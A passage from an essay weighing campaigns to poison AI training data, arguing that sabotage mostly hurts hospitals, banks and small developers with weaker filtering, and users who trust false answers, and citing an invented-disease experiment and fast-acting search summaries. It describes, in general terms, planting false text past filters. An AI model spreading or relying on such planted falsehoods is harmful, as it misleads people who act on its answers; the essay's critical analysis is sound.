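The damage may also fall mainly on organizations other than the companies that campaigners most want to stop. TechRadar points out that large AI companies filter their training data, while systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies often use narrower datasets with fewer security checks. Small developers who train on public text without a large filtering team could be similarly exposed.

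A campaigner could answer that the companies are responsible, because they collect text without permission and sell answers they haven't checked. That complaint is reasonable, but the person who follows a false answer had no part in either decision. Someone who believes that AI might destroy humanity could also argue that slowing its development justifies a few bad answers, but there is no evidence yet that sabotage slows it. A model with hidden faults may also be more dangerous than a reliable one if people keep using it.

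Osmanovic Thunström's experiment made the same point about unreliable answers more carefully. She used a small amount of text about a mild condition, filled it with clues that the condition was invented, consulted doctors and patients about possible harm, and later explained the experiment publicly. Even so, other researchers cited the disease as real.

Live search makes the objection stronger. Campaigners who target training have to get their text past the filters and then wait for a new model, and the text may still have no effect. The same text can mislead someone using a search summary within days, without changing the model the campaigners wanted to damage.
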